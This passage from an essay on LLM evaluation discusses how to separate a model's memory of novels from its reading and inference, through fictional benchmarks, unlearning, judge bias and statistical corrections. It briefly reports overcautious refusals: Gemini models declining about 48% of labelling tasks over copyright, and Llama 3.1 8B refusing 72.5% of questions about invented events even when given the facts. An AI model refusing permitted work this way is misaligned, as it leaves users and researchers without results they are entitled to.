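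A developer's stated cutoff is also an unreliable guide to what a model knows. In *NeoQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo weekly news quizzes covering June 2022 to September 2024, without any articles to consult. Its accuracy was higher on older news and dropped sharply around March 2023, although its stated cutoff was December 2023. The researchers suspect that different sources effectively have different cutoffs. Novels also carry the opposite risk, because a model may learn about a book before its publication date from excerpts and advance reviews.

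Asking the questions without the book first is therefore a useful check. *SagaScale* (2026), another test built from full-length novels, gave four models only the title and the question. They got between 3.8% and 6.9% right, so they could answer few of the questions from memory. But low closed-book scores don't prove that a model has never seen a book. The five probes that Zhang and colleagues used to screen stories for ANIMASK give stronger evidence.

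Some newer NoCha results come from the test's public sample, which contains only out-of-copyright classics rather than unread novels. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used this sample in *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding* to test a method that gives a model a summary of the book along with retrieved passages. Their trained 14-billion-parameter model got 49–56% of pairs right, while an ordinary retrieval system with the untrained version got 11–17%. The training data included claims that Pham and colleagues had generated about public-domain fiction, so the training and test sets may share some books. The published percentages are also consistent with a sample of only 63 pairs, in which each pair accounts for 1.6 percentage points.

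Keeping a test like this up to date means paying for new claims whenever training cutoffs move. The original collection cost about $3,330, including quality checks, and running the closed models cost about $8,000 more. Copyright can also limit testing, since two Gemini models refused to produce a label in about 48% of cases.

Pham and colleagues estimate that a machine-written claim costs about $0.05, compared with $1.70 for a human-written one, but the two kinds don't measure quite the same thing. After training on machine-written claims, Llama 3.1 8B got 76.0% of pairs right on new machine-written claims but only 32.2% on the human-written claims in NoCha. The researchers attribute the gap to human readers asking about details that a machine-written outline often leaves out.

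New books also make it hard to compare models over time, because the new claims may be easier or harder than the old ones. Running an older model on the new books would help, since a change in its score can't be due to improvements in the model.

### Worlds invented for the test

An invented world avoids the problem of publication dates, at least until somebody publishes it. In *NeoQA*, GPT-4o wrote 15 independent timelines of ten fictional news events each, along with 1,800 articles and the questions about them. It built each timeline as follows:

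1. GPT-4o writes a one-sentence summary of the first event.
2. It expands the summary into 20 to 30 single-sentence facts, then checks and revises them.
3. It invents names for the people, organisations and places involved and keeps a record of what is true of each. The researchers compare the names with Wikipedia to avoid well-known real ones.
4. It writes several summaries of what could happen next, only one of which can be true. A random draw selects one, and the process returns to step 2.

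The next event is drawn at random because invented names alone do little to stop a model from relying on memory. GPT-4o might retell a real scandal with the names changed, and a model that remembered the scandal could then predict the rest. In one timeline, a company called Amber Glaze Delights faces questions about where it gets its ingredients. One possible next event was the company suspending operations for an internal audit, but the draw selected a different one.

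If GPT-4o offers $k$ equally likely continuations at each of the nine steps between ten events, a model can guess the whole sequence with probability

$$P(\text{whole sequence}) = \left(\frac{1}{k}\right)^9.$$

With three continuations, that is one chance in 19,683. But the draw makes only the main turns of the story hard to predict. GPT-4o still writes the 20 to 30 facts about each event in its usual way, so another language model may easily predict many of them.

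Some questions require a model to combine two facts or calculate the time between events. Because the researchers know which article contains which fact, they can ask the same question with all the evidence or with a necessary article missing. Other questions contain a false assumption or ask for a detail that the timeline doesn't supply. Each question has seven options, one of which is "unanswerable". Glockner and colleagues found that models often missed small mismatches between the question and the articles, and tended to guess when a necessary fact was missing.

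A model can't fill such a gap from memory here, as it legitimately could with real news, so an answer given without sufficient evidence must be a guess. The tester still has to report results for answerable and unanswerable questions separately, because 4,802 of the 5,959 test items have no answer in the supplied articles, and a model that always chose "unanswerable" would be right 81% of the time.

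Writing a consistent world is also difficult. Glockner and colleagues discarded 1,122 questions, or 42.5% of the answerable ones, because GPT-4o couldn't answer them from the facts it had used to write them. In the final set, a majority of three annotators agreed with the official answer on 94% of 350 sampled items, but they agreed with one another only moderately (Fleiss's kappa of 0.516), so some questions are hard even for people.

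The researchers expect the test to remain reliable for future models. They encrypt the release and prohibit modified copies to keep the test out of training data. This should reduce accidental training, but a model trained on a decrypted copy could memorise Amber Glaze Delights just as it memorises Hogwarts. It would be safer to keep the procedure and generate a new world for each round of testing.

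### Invented events in the real world

*Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) sets its invented events in the real world's future, from 2030 to 2035. The data covers elections, sporting events, natural disasters and similar subjects, with 24,530 people, places and other entities. Humans checked all the entities for consistency and edited about 35% of them. For example, a typhoon's wind speed has to match its severity, and no two disasters can happen in the same place at the same time.

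Zheng and colleagues chose future events because altered facts about the present clash with the rest of what a model has learned. If a test moves the United Kingdom to Oceania, for example, it is unclear whether the country's teams can win the European football championship. In MQuAKE-CF, an earlier collection of altered facts, 38.4% of the original pairs (such as "UK" and "Europe") appear together in at least 1,000 Wikipedia articles, compared with 0.39% for the invented future events. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on altered facts about such common pairs, it correctly answered only 17.9% of questions about related facts.

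Changing which house Harry belongs to would affect nearly every chapter, and a model's mistakes could come from the resulting confusion. This problem is milder if the change is to who gave Harry his broom, since few other facts depend on the giver.

A model may refuse to discuss invented events set in the future. With existing methods that retrieve the relevant facts and put them in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 17.1% accuracy on such events. It declined to answer 72.5% of the time, even when the prompt contained the facts. Counting every refusal as a failure of inference would badly underestimate the model.

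Zheng and colleagues therefore also trained models on synthetic news articles about the events, and on questions with preferred and rejected answers. This raised accuracy by about 14 points over earlier methods. A question about a typhoon's wind speed tests reading if the facts are in the prompt, but it tests memory if the model learned them in training. A question that links three facts from training tests both memory and inference.

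The events will stay purely fictional for only a few years. The data includes a 2034 World Cup, and models trained after the real tournament will have learned a result that may contradict the invented one.

### Guessing what happens next

A model that has never seen a story may still predict parts of it correctly because its training included similar ones. It can predict that a severe typhoon causes floods, that a company accused of misconduct promises an investigation, or that the unpopular teacher at a school for wizards turns out to be on the hero's side. In the quizzes on real news that Glockner and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo, accuracy on events after its training remained above the 25% expected by chance, probably because common sense ruled out some of the options.

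The remedy is to ask every question without the story and use that score as the baseline. Let $P$ be the accuracy with the story, $g$ the accuracy without it, and $a$ the share of questions that the model answers by using the story. If the model guesses equally well on the questions it can't derive from the text, then

$$P = a + (1-a)\,g, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = \frac{P-g}{1-g}.$$

A model that scores 80% with the story and 45% without it has $a = 0.35/0.55$, or about 64%. Assuming a baseline of 25% instead would give 73%. The formula is only approximate, because questions that are easy to guess are often easy to derive too.

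Random choice can also directly limit how often guesses are right. Suppose a tester invents a school with five teachers and draws lots to decide which one gives a pupil a flying carpet. If nothing else in the story points to the giver, knowing the genre cannot raise a guesser's accuracy above one in five. The tester should draw lots before writing the scene, so that the scene fits the result, and should ask who gave the carpet rather than ask about something the genre makes likely.

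Choosing a story's details at random gives researchers a lot of control, but it can't produce the motives and hints that make a novel coherent, so a heavily randomised story may resemble a list of facts. It may also be shorter and plainer than *Harry Potter*, and those differences could affect a model's score as much as its unfamiliarity with the story does.

### Training a model on invented events

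A tester can only estimate what was in an existing model's training data. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) instead trained models further on invented documents, so they knew exactly which of these each model had been trained on and how often.

GPT-4o used random words as inspiration to write 100 short premises for events that could have happened but didn't. It expanded each premise into a fact sheet, then wrote 15 documents about it in the style of news articles, social media, encyclopedia entries, company manuals and blogs. It then wrote five questions for each of the 1,500 documents. The researchers removed duplicates and any question that GPT-4o could answer without the document, which left 3,036 of the 7,500 questions.

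They distinguish verbatim memorisation from factual memorisation, which is close to gist memory, and add a third kind, stylistic memorisation, in which a model learns the format and typical phrases of the documents without the facts. Stylistic memorisation is easy to overlook because it can still improve the model's answers.

The experiments used base models from the Llama and Gemma families. On average, 5% of the training samples were fictional and the rest were ordinary web text. To test for verbatim memorisation, the researchers gave a model the beginning of a document and checked whether it reproduced the last 50 tokens exactly. Models almost never did this before training or for documents held out of the training. For documents in the training set, the rate rose with repeated exposure.

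Factual learning followed a different pattern. Early in training, models got better at predicting both the documents they had trained on and those they hadn't seen. Later, they kept improving on the training documents but got worse on the others. The researchers therefore ran their main experiments for fewer than five passes through the documents, before the strongest models had memorised all the endings. When fictional text made up half or all of the training samples, the early improvement on unseen documents disappeared and the models seemed only to memorise wording.

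The form of the text also mattered. Training on the fact sheets, which plainly list the people, places and events, improved answers to the questions least, while varied documents about the same events helped more. The models soon predicted the fact sheets almost perfectly but could make little use of the facts in them, which is the opposite of knowing a plot without its wording. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because there were far fewer fact sheets, so the models saw each one many more times. Still, the result fits the idea that a model learns the plot of *Harry Potter* well because so many people have retold it in their own words.

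The most revealing experiment trained models on documents about two-thirds of the events and left out every document about the rest. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on questions with four options:

| Questions about | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the training documents | 31.9% | 45.3% | 13.4 points |
| Events left out of training | 30.5% | 43.4% | 12.9 points |

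The model improved by 13 points on events it had read about and by half a point less on events it had never read about. If Kirchenbauer and colleagues had tested only the first group, the gain would have looked like memory of the facts. The half-point difference could easily be due to chance, although the sample is small enough that the real difference could be as large as four points. The researchers conclude that the model mostly learned general patterns in the documents.

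Badly chosen options explain part of this. One held-out question asks who discovered a phenomenon called the Waterfall Whisper, and the options are "tie", "Western and Eastern", "acoustic engineering and psychological principles" and "Thomas Bright". Only the last is a person, so the answer is easy to guess. "Western and Eastern" was an option in nearly a third of all the questions, and the untrained model often chose it. Of the questions the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, it had originally picked "Western and Eastern" in 26% in the first group and 30% in the second. The researchers had checked that GPT-4o couldn't answer the questions without the documents, but they did this before adding the options.

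The models also showed some sign of learning facts. Models trained on some documents about every event did better on the questions than models trained on only two-thirds of the events. A clearer result would need answer options that all fit the question equally well, so that a model couldn't improve by learning what a suitable answer looks like.

This kind of experiment requires a model whose weights the tester can change, and enough computing power to train it. It also poorly imitates how models learn about *Harry Potter*, because the invented documents made up 5% of the training samples. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest that the share in a full training run might be 0.0005% or less, and nobody knows whether the results would carry over to such a run.

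### Combining facts from separate documents

Details of a plot are usually scattered across a model's training documents. One website may mention that McGonagall gave Harry his broom and another that she heads Gryffindor. In *EpiK-Eval* (2023), Prato, Huang and colleagues tested whether models could combine such details. They trained some models on short invented stories, each in a single document, and others on the same stories with each sentence in a separate document. They then asked questions that required information from several sentences, such as how often something happened or what came first. The prompt didn't include the story.

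The models trained on whole stories did much better. Those trained on the pieces often recalled a story wrongly, adding or changing events, so their wrong answers weren't necessarily failures of inference. The experiment still showed that a model can store every sentence of a story without treating the sentences as one story. The models were small and are now old, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can do.

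Later experiments found that models can combine information from separate documents under some conditions. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues trained a model on distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code. The model could then name the city as Paris, although no training document did so. In *The Two-Hop Curse*, the same year, Balesni, Korbak and Evans found that models that had learned pairs of invented facts from separate documents could combine them when allowed to write out the steps, but otherwise did no better than chance.

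A tester who asks whether Harry's broom came from the head of his own house should therefore try the question with and without written reasoning. If the model succeeds only with reasoning, it has probably stored both facts but not the conclusion. If it succeeds without reasoning, it may have stored the conclusion or combined the facts internally.

### Removing Harry Potter from a model

Another way to make a novel unfamiliar to a model is to make the model forget it. In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Eldan and Russinovich tried to make Llama 2 7B continue a passage about Harry as if it had never read the books. They used two methods to work out what such a model would write.

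First, they trained a copy of the model further on the books, which made it even more likely to produce details from the series. For each position in the text, let $v_{\text{base}}$ be the original model's scores for the possible next tokens and $v_{\text{trained}}$ the scores of the copy. They calculated new scores

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{base}} - \alpha \max(0,\, v_{\text{trained}} - v_{\text{base}}),$$

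where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. If the extra training made "Ron" more likely as the name of Harry's friend, the formula lowers its score, and an ordinary name can take first place. Second, they replaced names and invented words with generic ones, so that "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", and recorded how the original model would continue the altered text. They then trained the original model to give the generic continuations in response to the real text.

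This took about one hour on a single graphics processor. Afterwards, the model seldom produced recognisable *Harry Potter* content when the researchers prompted it to continue a passage, and its scores on general tests barely changed.

Lynch, Guo and colleagues evaluated the same model more widely in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), with less favourable results. It still showed little familiarity with the books on the original measure. But it answered questions about *Harry Potter* roughly as well as before the removal, and the researchers could detect about as much knowledge of the series in its internal activity. The removal had also damaged its knowledge of related subjects. So the training had mainly changed what the model tended to write, and left much of its knowledge of the series in place.

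However, a model may answer correctly after removal for more than one reason. If it answers that McGonagall gave Harry his broom, it may still have the scene memorised. It may also have lost the scene but retained the facts that McGonagall heads Harry's house and that Snape dislikes him, and inferred that she was more likely than Snape to have given it. Questions with a surprising answer, such as who refereed the match against Hufflepuff, distinguish better between memory and inference.

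Whether a removal succeeded also depends on what it was supposed to cover. Shi, Lee and colleagues, in *MUSE* (2024), tested eight methods for removing the text of the *Harry Potter* books while keeping what the model had learned from a fan wiki about the series. After such a removal, the model should still answer many questions about the plot, so a correct answer is not evidence that the removal failed. A tester who wants the story to be unfamiliar would also have to remove the wiki, reviews, study guides and fan fiction.

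The ideal comparison for a model whose knowledge of *Harry Potter* has been removed is a model with the same training except for everything about *Harry Potter*. If the comparison model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and the model after removal does so 60% of the time, the extra 20 points suggest residual memory. Retraining a large model from scratch is far too expensive for most testers, but the comparison is practical with invented material. In *TOFU* (2024), Maini, Feng and colleagues trained models on facts about 200 invented authors, applied several removal methods, and compared the resulting models with ones that had never seen the facts to be removed. None of the methods produced a model that behaved as if it had never learned those facts.

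## Checking what a difference in scores shows

Suppose a tester writes four-option multiple-choice questions about a famous series and an unfamiliar fantasy novel, then gives a model both sets, with and without the text. The results below are invented.

| | Without the text | With the text |
|---|---|---|
| Famous series | 70% | 92% |
| Unfamiliar novel | 27% | 84% |

When given the text, the model scores eight points higher on the famous series. This could mean that it reads famous books better, or only that it had already memorised many of the answers. To tell which, we first need to estimate how many it had memorised.

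### Correcting for guessing

Let $k$ be the share of questions about the famous series that the model can answer from memory. If it guesses at random on the others, it gets a quarter of those right, so

$$0.70 = k + 0.25\,(1-k), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad k = \frac{0.70-0.25}{0.75} = 0.60.$$

Out of 100 questions, the model knows the answers to 60 and gets another 10 right by luck. If it always answers the 60 known questions correctly when it has the text, then 32 of its 92 correct answers come from the other 40 questions. Its accuracy on those is

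$$\frac{0.92-0.60}{1-0.60} = 0.80.$$

The same calculation for the unfamiliar novel gives 3% known from memory and 84% accuracy on the rest. So the model did slightly worse on the famous series than on the novel when it didn't already know the answer. Its overall score was eight points higher on the series only because it could answer more of those questions without reading anything.

That conclusion is fragile, because fairly small changes to the assumptions can reverse it:

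| What changes for the famous series | Known from memory | Accuracy on the rest, with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 80% |
| The model half-remembers 30% of the answers, enough to rule out two options | 50% | 84% |
| The long prompt makes it miss 5% of the questions it knows | 60% | 87.5% |
| The text reminds it of answers to another 10% of the questions | 70% | 73% |

The case in the last row is quite realistic, since Calderon and colleagues found that models often store facts they can't produce when asked. A tester can check for the distraction effect by looking for questions that the model gets right without the text and wrong with it. The tester can also ask each question several times with the options in a different order, because the model's answer will tend to change if it is guessing and will stay the same if it isn't.

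The comparison also assumes that the leftover questions about the famous series are as hard as the questions about the unfamiliar novel. They are probably harder, because the model is more likely to have memorised major events than obscure details. Even if every assumption holds, 400 questions about the famous series would leave only 160 whose answers the model hadn't memorised. The standard error on a score of 80% would then be about three points, so the difference between 80% and 84% could easily be due to chance.

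### Other explanations for the gap

Stored answers are only one possible reason for a gap between familiar and unfamiliar material. The model may find familiar names easier to process, one set of questions may be harder, or some of the questions may be faulty. Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | Check | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | Change a fact in the text but keep the names | The model gives the old answer |
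| Easier processing of familiar names | Rename the characters in an unfamiliar novel too | The score falls there as well |
| Unequal difficulty | Give both sets, with the text, to people who have read neither book | People show a similar gap |
| Damaged items | Ask people to answer the altered questions from the altered text, and drop those they can't answer | The gap shrinks |

Changing a fact can prove that a model relies on memory, but it can't prove that the model doesn't. Models in the *MemoReason* experiments seldom gave the real-world answer to a fictitious question, yet their scores fell. Tighidet and colleagues also asked reasoning questions whose answers stayed the same when the names and numbers were replaced, so a stored answer would still have been right. GPT-OSS 20B lost 3.3 points on these questions and 7.0 on questions whose answers changed, while Olmo 3 7B Instruct lost 6.0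 and 7.8. Wrong stored answers therefore probably don't explain the whole drop in scores. The evidence is imperfect, because the two groups contained different questions and the new names may have stopped the models from recognising the subject and retrieving a correct stored answer.

To allow for the effect of the names themselves, the tester can measure how much renaming lowers the model's score on a novel it has never seen, and subtract that from the drop on the famous series. Suppose the score falls by six points on the series and four on the unseen novel. The four points can't come from memory of the novel, so memory can account for only about two of the six. Using replacement names as common as the originals also helps. Jiang and Ferraro's same-culture names come closer to this than their names from another culture.

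The easiest way to avoid unequal difficulty is to ask the same questions in both versions. Tighidet and colleagues criticise CofCa, an earlier benchmark, for using different questions for real and fictitious material, which they argue could by itself explain the gap in scores it reported. A tester can't ask the same questions about a famous series and an unread novel, so they need human scores to compare the two.

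Even a few damaged questions can create a large gap in scores. Suppose 4% of the renamed questions no longer have a correct option, and the model gets 92% of the sound questions and 25% of the damaged ones right. Its score falls by 2.7 points, which is as large as some of the published effects of renaming. Clues in the wording raise the score instead, because they make a damaged question too easy.

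### Automatic judges that know the same books

A program can mark multiple-choice answers, but open-ended answers need a judge. Testers often use another language model, which was probably also trained on *Harry Potter*. They normally give this model a reference answer, but it may not follow the reference if that conflicts with what it has memorised.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this with 13 judge models. They replaced the reference answers to ordinary factual questions with wrong ones, then showed the judges responses that matched either the original or the replacement. For example, they replaced the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, or with somebody who wasn't a footballer. The judges were supposed to follow the reference, however odd it was. These are some of the results on science questions with randomly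 chosen replacements.

| Judge | Accuracy with the original reference | Accuracy with the replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

A judge that rejected every response would score 50%, and the judges did tend to reject responses that matched the replaced reference. The drop in score almost disappeared when the replacement agreed with what the judge had memorised, which is good evidence that the conflict with memory caused the errors. The drop was larger when the replacement was a famous person. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor more detailed instructions solved the problem.

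Questions with a counterfactual premise create this conflict. Suppose the tester stipulates that Professor Flitwick gave Harry the broom and asks which house the giver heads. The correct answer is Ravenclaw, but a judge that has memorised McGonagall as the giver may accept only Gryffindor. If a model answers 90% of both the ordinary and the counterfactual questions correctly, and the judge wrongly rejects a tenth of the correct counterfactual answers, the model's counterfactual score falls to 81%, and the judge's errors look like a nine-point drop in the model's reasoning.

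GPT-5's results suggest that this problem is much smaller in newer judges. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that it could be worse in stronger models, but infers this from how GPT-5.2 answered questions when the context contradicted its memory. Its direct evidence about judging comes from 50 hand-checked examples and GPT-4o. I think the direct test of GPT-5 is the better guide, though that test didn't use novels.

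Ahn and colleagues tested how much reference labels help a model judge responses about novels. They marked 300 of GPT-4 Turbo's role-played responses by hand, then had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judge the same responses with and without the correct labels for what the character should know. Both judges agreed more closely with the human marks when they had the labels. Because these labels matched the canon, the result shows that labels help a judge that recalls a book poorly, but not that a judge that recalls it well would follow labels that contradict it.

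In a smaller check, Ahn and colleagues compared the GPT-4 judge with human raters on 50 questions, answered by four methods. The judge accepted 33 to 42 answers per method, and the raters accepted 31.5 to 40.5 on average. The judge's count was slightly higher for every method, so the ranking hardly changed. But when it rated how well answers fitted a character's personality, it seemed to give higher scores to characters who talked freely about things they couldn't know. A tester who combined the two ratings could therefore reward the error that the test is meant to detect.

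Using a judge only for responses that a program can't score is safer. Tighidet and colleagues first looked for an exact match with the correct answer and sent only the remaining responses to a judge. The judge agreed with people on all 200 sampled examples, which still allows for an error rate of up to about 1.5%. For *Harry Potter*, the tester should check the judge separately on ordinary and counterfactual answers. It might also help to leave out the question and ask the judge only whether the response names Ravenclaw, since McGonagall would then be less likely to influence the result.

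### Why questions about one book are not independent

A hundred questions about one book provide less information than a hundred questions about a hundred books. If the model knows the book well, it will get many of them right for the same reason. The usual standard error doesn't account for this, so it makes the score look more precise than it is.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a correction from the social sciences. The tester first subtracts the average score for the whole test from the score on each question. Let $x_{b,i}$ be the result for question $i$ about book $b$, $n$ the number of questions and $\text{SE}$ the usual standard error. The square of the corrected standard error is

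$$\text{SE}^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_b \sum_{i<j} x_{b,i}\,x_{b,j},$$

where the inner sum covers each pair of questions about the same book once.

The added term is positive if answers to questions about the same book tend to be right or wrong together. Miller applied the formula to DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. The test was only about as informative as 1,030 independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error rose by 10%.

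The tester can get a similar result by resampling whole books, a method called the *cluster bootstrap*:

1. Draw as many books as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep every question about each drawn book and calculate the overall score.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

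*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) also describes the hierarchical bootstrap, a more cautious version that allows for chance in the choice of items within each group as well. Software such as the Python library *evalci* (2026) makes it fairly easy to resample whole groups, and can also treat repeated answers to one question as a group.

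The *TIMECHARA* results show how much the standard error can grow when the calculation accounts for questions being grouped by series. Ahn and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo 25 questions with a false premise about each of four series. It responded correctly to 6 about *Harry Potter*, 17 about *The Lord of the Rings*, 5 about *Twilight* and 16 about *The Hunger Games*, or 44% overall. If all 100 questions were independent, the standard error would be 5 points. Resampling whole series raises it to about 11, because a sample may include *Twilight* twice and leave out *The Lord of the Rings*.

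Even 11 points is too small, because four series are too few to estimate reliably how much scores vary between series. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests with known true scores and found that ordinary and clustered intervals were too narrow when there was little data. A standard correction for small samples (Student's $t$-distribution) gives a 95% interval of about 3% to 85% for the *TIMECHARA* example, which is almost useless. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model in which each group of questions has its own accuracy, drawn from a shared distribution. This model represents the uncertainty more accurately, but it can't make up for a lack of books.

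A tester who uses only *Harry Potter* can't resample series, since every draw would return the same one. Resampling chapters would show how precisely the test measures the model's knowledge of *Harry Potter*, but not its knowledge of famous series in general.

Wider intervals don't always change the conclusion. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compares research proposals written by language models, with six comparisons for each of 200 sets of background literature. Resampling whole sets widened the intervals by 11–27%, but the ranking of the models was the same in all 10,000 resamples.

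Asking the same questions in two versions, such as original and renamed, also makes the estimate more precise. The tester takes the difference on each question before resampling, so a question that is hard in both versions adds little noise. If the two sets of scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. Tighidet and colleagues used paired questions and resampled whole documents. GPT-OSS 20B lost 3.3 points on questions with unchanged answers, with a 95% interval of 0.1 to 6.5 points, so even a carefully matched test may leave the size of an effect very uncertain.

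### Leaked questions and popular books

Once a test is public, later models may train on its questions and answers. In the invented example, suppose a new model scores 45% on the unfamiliar novel without the text, up from 27%. Corrected for guessing, a score of 45% means the model can answer about 27% of the questions without guessing, so the novel no longer serves well as unfamiliar material. The model's score with the text will probably rise too, narrowing the gap between the novel and the famous series. A tester who didn't repeat the closed-book test could wrongly conclude that the new model relies less on memory.

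The tester can check for a leak by randomly choosing half of the material to keep private before releasing the rest. If a later model scores 90% on the public half and 82% on the private half, leakage is the most likely reason, because random choice makes the halves about equally difficult. Dividing the material by event is better than dividing it by question, since a public question about Harry's broom could reveal the answer to a private one.

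Generating new material is a more lasting solution. In *Beyond Known Facts* (Amalvy and Huang, 2026), a program learns patterns from a database of real events and uses them to predict facts for 2026. A language model then describes the predicted facts in prose. Models trained on news from 2026 may have learned facts that contradict some of these predictions, but the same program can produce facts for a later year. Tighidet and colleagues' templates could also supply new names and numbers for each round of testing.

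The choice of books also biases the results. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that all their novels are in English and come from English-speaking countries. Researchers also chose these series because models know them well. The results probably overstate how much memory helps models answer questions about ordinary novels, since Cooper and colleagues found that most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. Renaming also lowered most models' scores on questions about a Chinese television drama, so the problem extends beyond English. But its size could be quite different for series popular in other languages, and a tester would have to measure it there.

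### Are recall and inference really separate?

One objection to these tests is that recall and inference may not be separate processes inside a model. Two studies from 2025 support it.

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on addition and on two-step questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" They assigned wrong answers to 5% of the training questions. No rule could produce these answers, so the models had to memorise them. The models did so almost perfectly and still answered new questions correctly.

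The researchers then looked at what the models computed before giving a memorised wrong answer. For the addition problems, they could read the first digit of the *correct* sum from the second-to-last layer about half the time. For the two-step questions, they removed information about the person linking the two steps (Adam's mentor) from the model's internal activity. This made the model substantially less likely to give its memorised answer, although it could in principle have recalled that answer without identifying the mentor. The models therefore seem to have recalled answers partly by using the steps of inference. However, these models had only four or eight layers, and nobody knows whether a large model recalls *Harry Potter* in the same way.

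In the other study, *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found signs of memory in the written reasoning of OLMo 2, a model with searchable training data. At each token of a reasoning step, they compared the probabilities the model gave to 20 candidate tokens with how often each candidate followed the same preceding words in the training data. A high correlation suggests that the model is continuing a familiar phrase. They calculated similar scores for associations with words in the question and with earlier parts of the answer. In one example, the model miscounted the fruit in a list and wrote that one kind was "appearing 5 times", apparently because "appearing 5" is a common phrase.

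Familiar phrases were the strongest of the three influences for up to 67% of the wrong tokens. The method assigns every wrong token to one of the three influences, even if none of them caused the mistake, so this doesn't mean that memory caused 67% of the errors. A more useful result is that memory seems to help on ordinary problems, where correct steps had higher memorisation scores than incorrect ones, but not on unusual problems, where correct steps had lower scores. If this is right, a model can rely on memory throughout an answer that looks like step-by-step inference.

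Nwadike and colleagues limit "memorisation" to nearly exact retrieval of text from training, and they warn against treating every correct recall as memorisation. A model that answers "McGonagall" without being given the text may have stored that answer whole or put it together from several remembered facts, and a closed-book score doesn't distinguish between the two.

I think the objection rules out some interpretations of the scores but not the tests themselves. In the worked example, it would be wrong to say that 60% of the model's thinking was recall. But we can still measure how much its accuracy depends on stored answers by seeing how much that accuracy changes when those answers are unavailable or wrong. Similarly, a teacher can find out how much a pupil depends on a calculator by taking it away, even though using one also requires some understanding of arithmetic.

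In Du and colleagues' work, for example, a model that had memorised 7143 as the answer to 3012 + 2473 would give that answer instead of 5485, although it could add other numbers correctly. Its answer depended on what it had stored, even if it also computed part of the correct sum along the way. A tester could discover this from the model's answers alone.

### From fiction to facts

The finding that models do better with material they know seems to carry over to factual subjects, since replacing names and numbers lowers scores on Wikipedia articles too. Amalvy and Huang also tested whether a system based on language models could extract facts and their dates from short descriptions. It did worse on predicted facts for 2026 than on known ones, which they attribute to the known facts having been in the training data. But the predictions only had to be plausible, so some may combine people and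 events in odd ways that make the descriptions harder to interpret. Testing people on both sets would help show whether the descriptions of predicted facts are harder even for readers who haven't memorised the known ones.

The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over, because it varies even within one factual test. In Tighidet and colleagues' experiments, the statistically significant losses on arithmetic questions with changed answers ranged from 4.7 to 7.2 points, while those on non-numerical inference questions were around 10. We therefore can't use a figure from *Harry Potter* to estimate how much a model depends on memory when it reads a contract or a medical record. To measure that, a tester would have to repeat the closed-book test and the paired comparison using contracts or records.

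Factual subjects also make it harder to decide which uses of memory count as a problem. Almost nothing outside the novels helps a model work out who gave Harry a broom, but general medical knowledge legitimately helps it interpret a patient's symptoms. A test that removed all general medical knowledge would measure a skill that no doctor needs. The test should remove only memory of the particular case, for example by changing the details of a published case report in a way that changes the diagnosis. Facts can also change over time, unlike the events of a finished series. A reference answer that contradicts a model's memory may just be more recent, so the tester needs to establish its date before counting the disagreement as an error.
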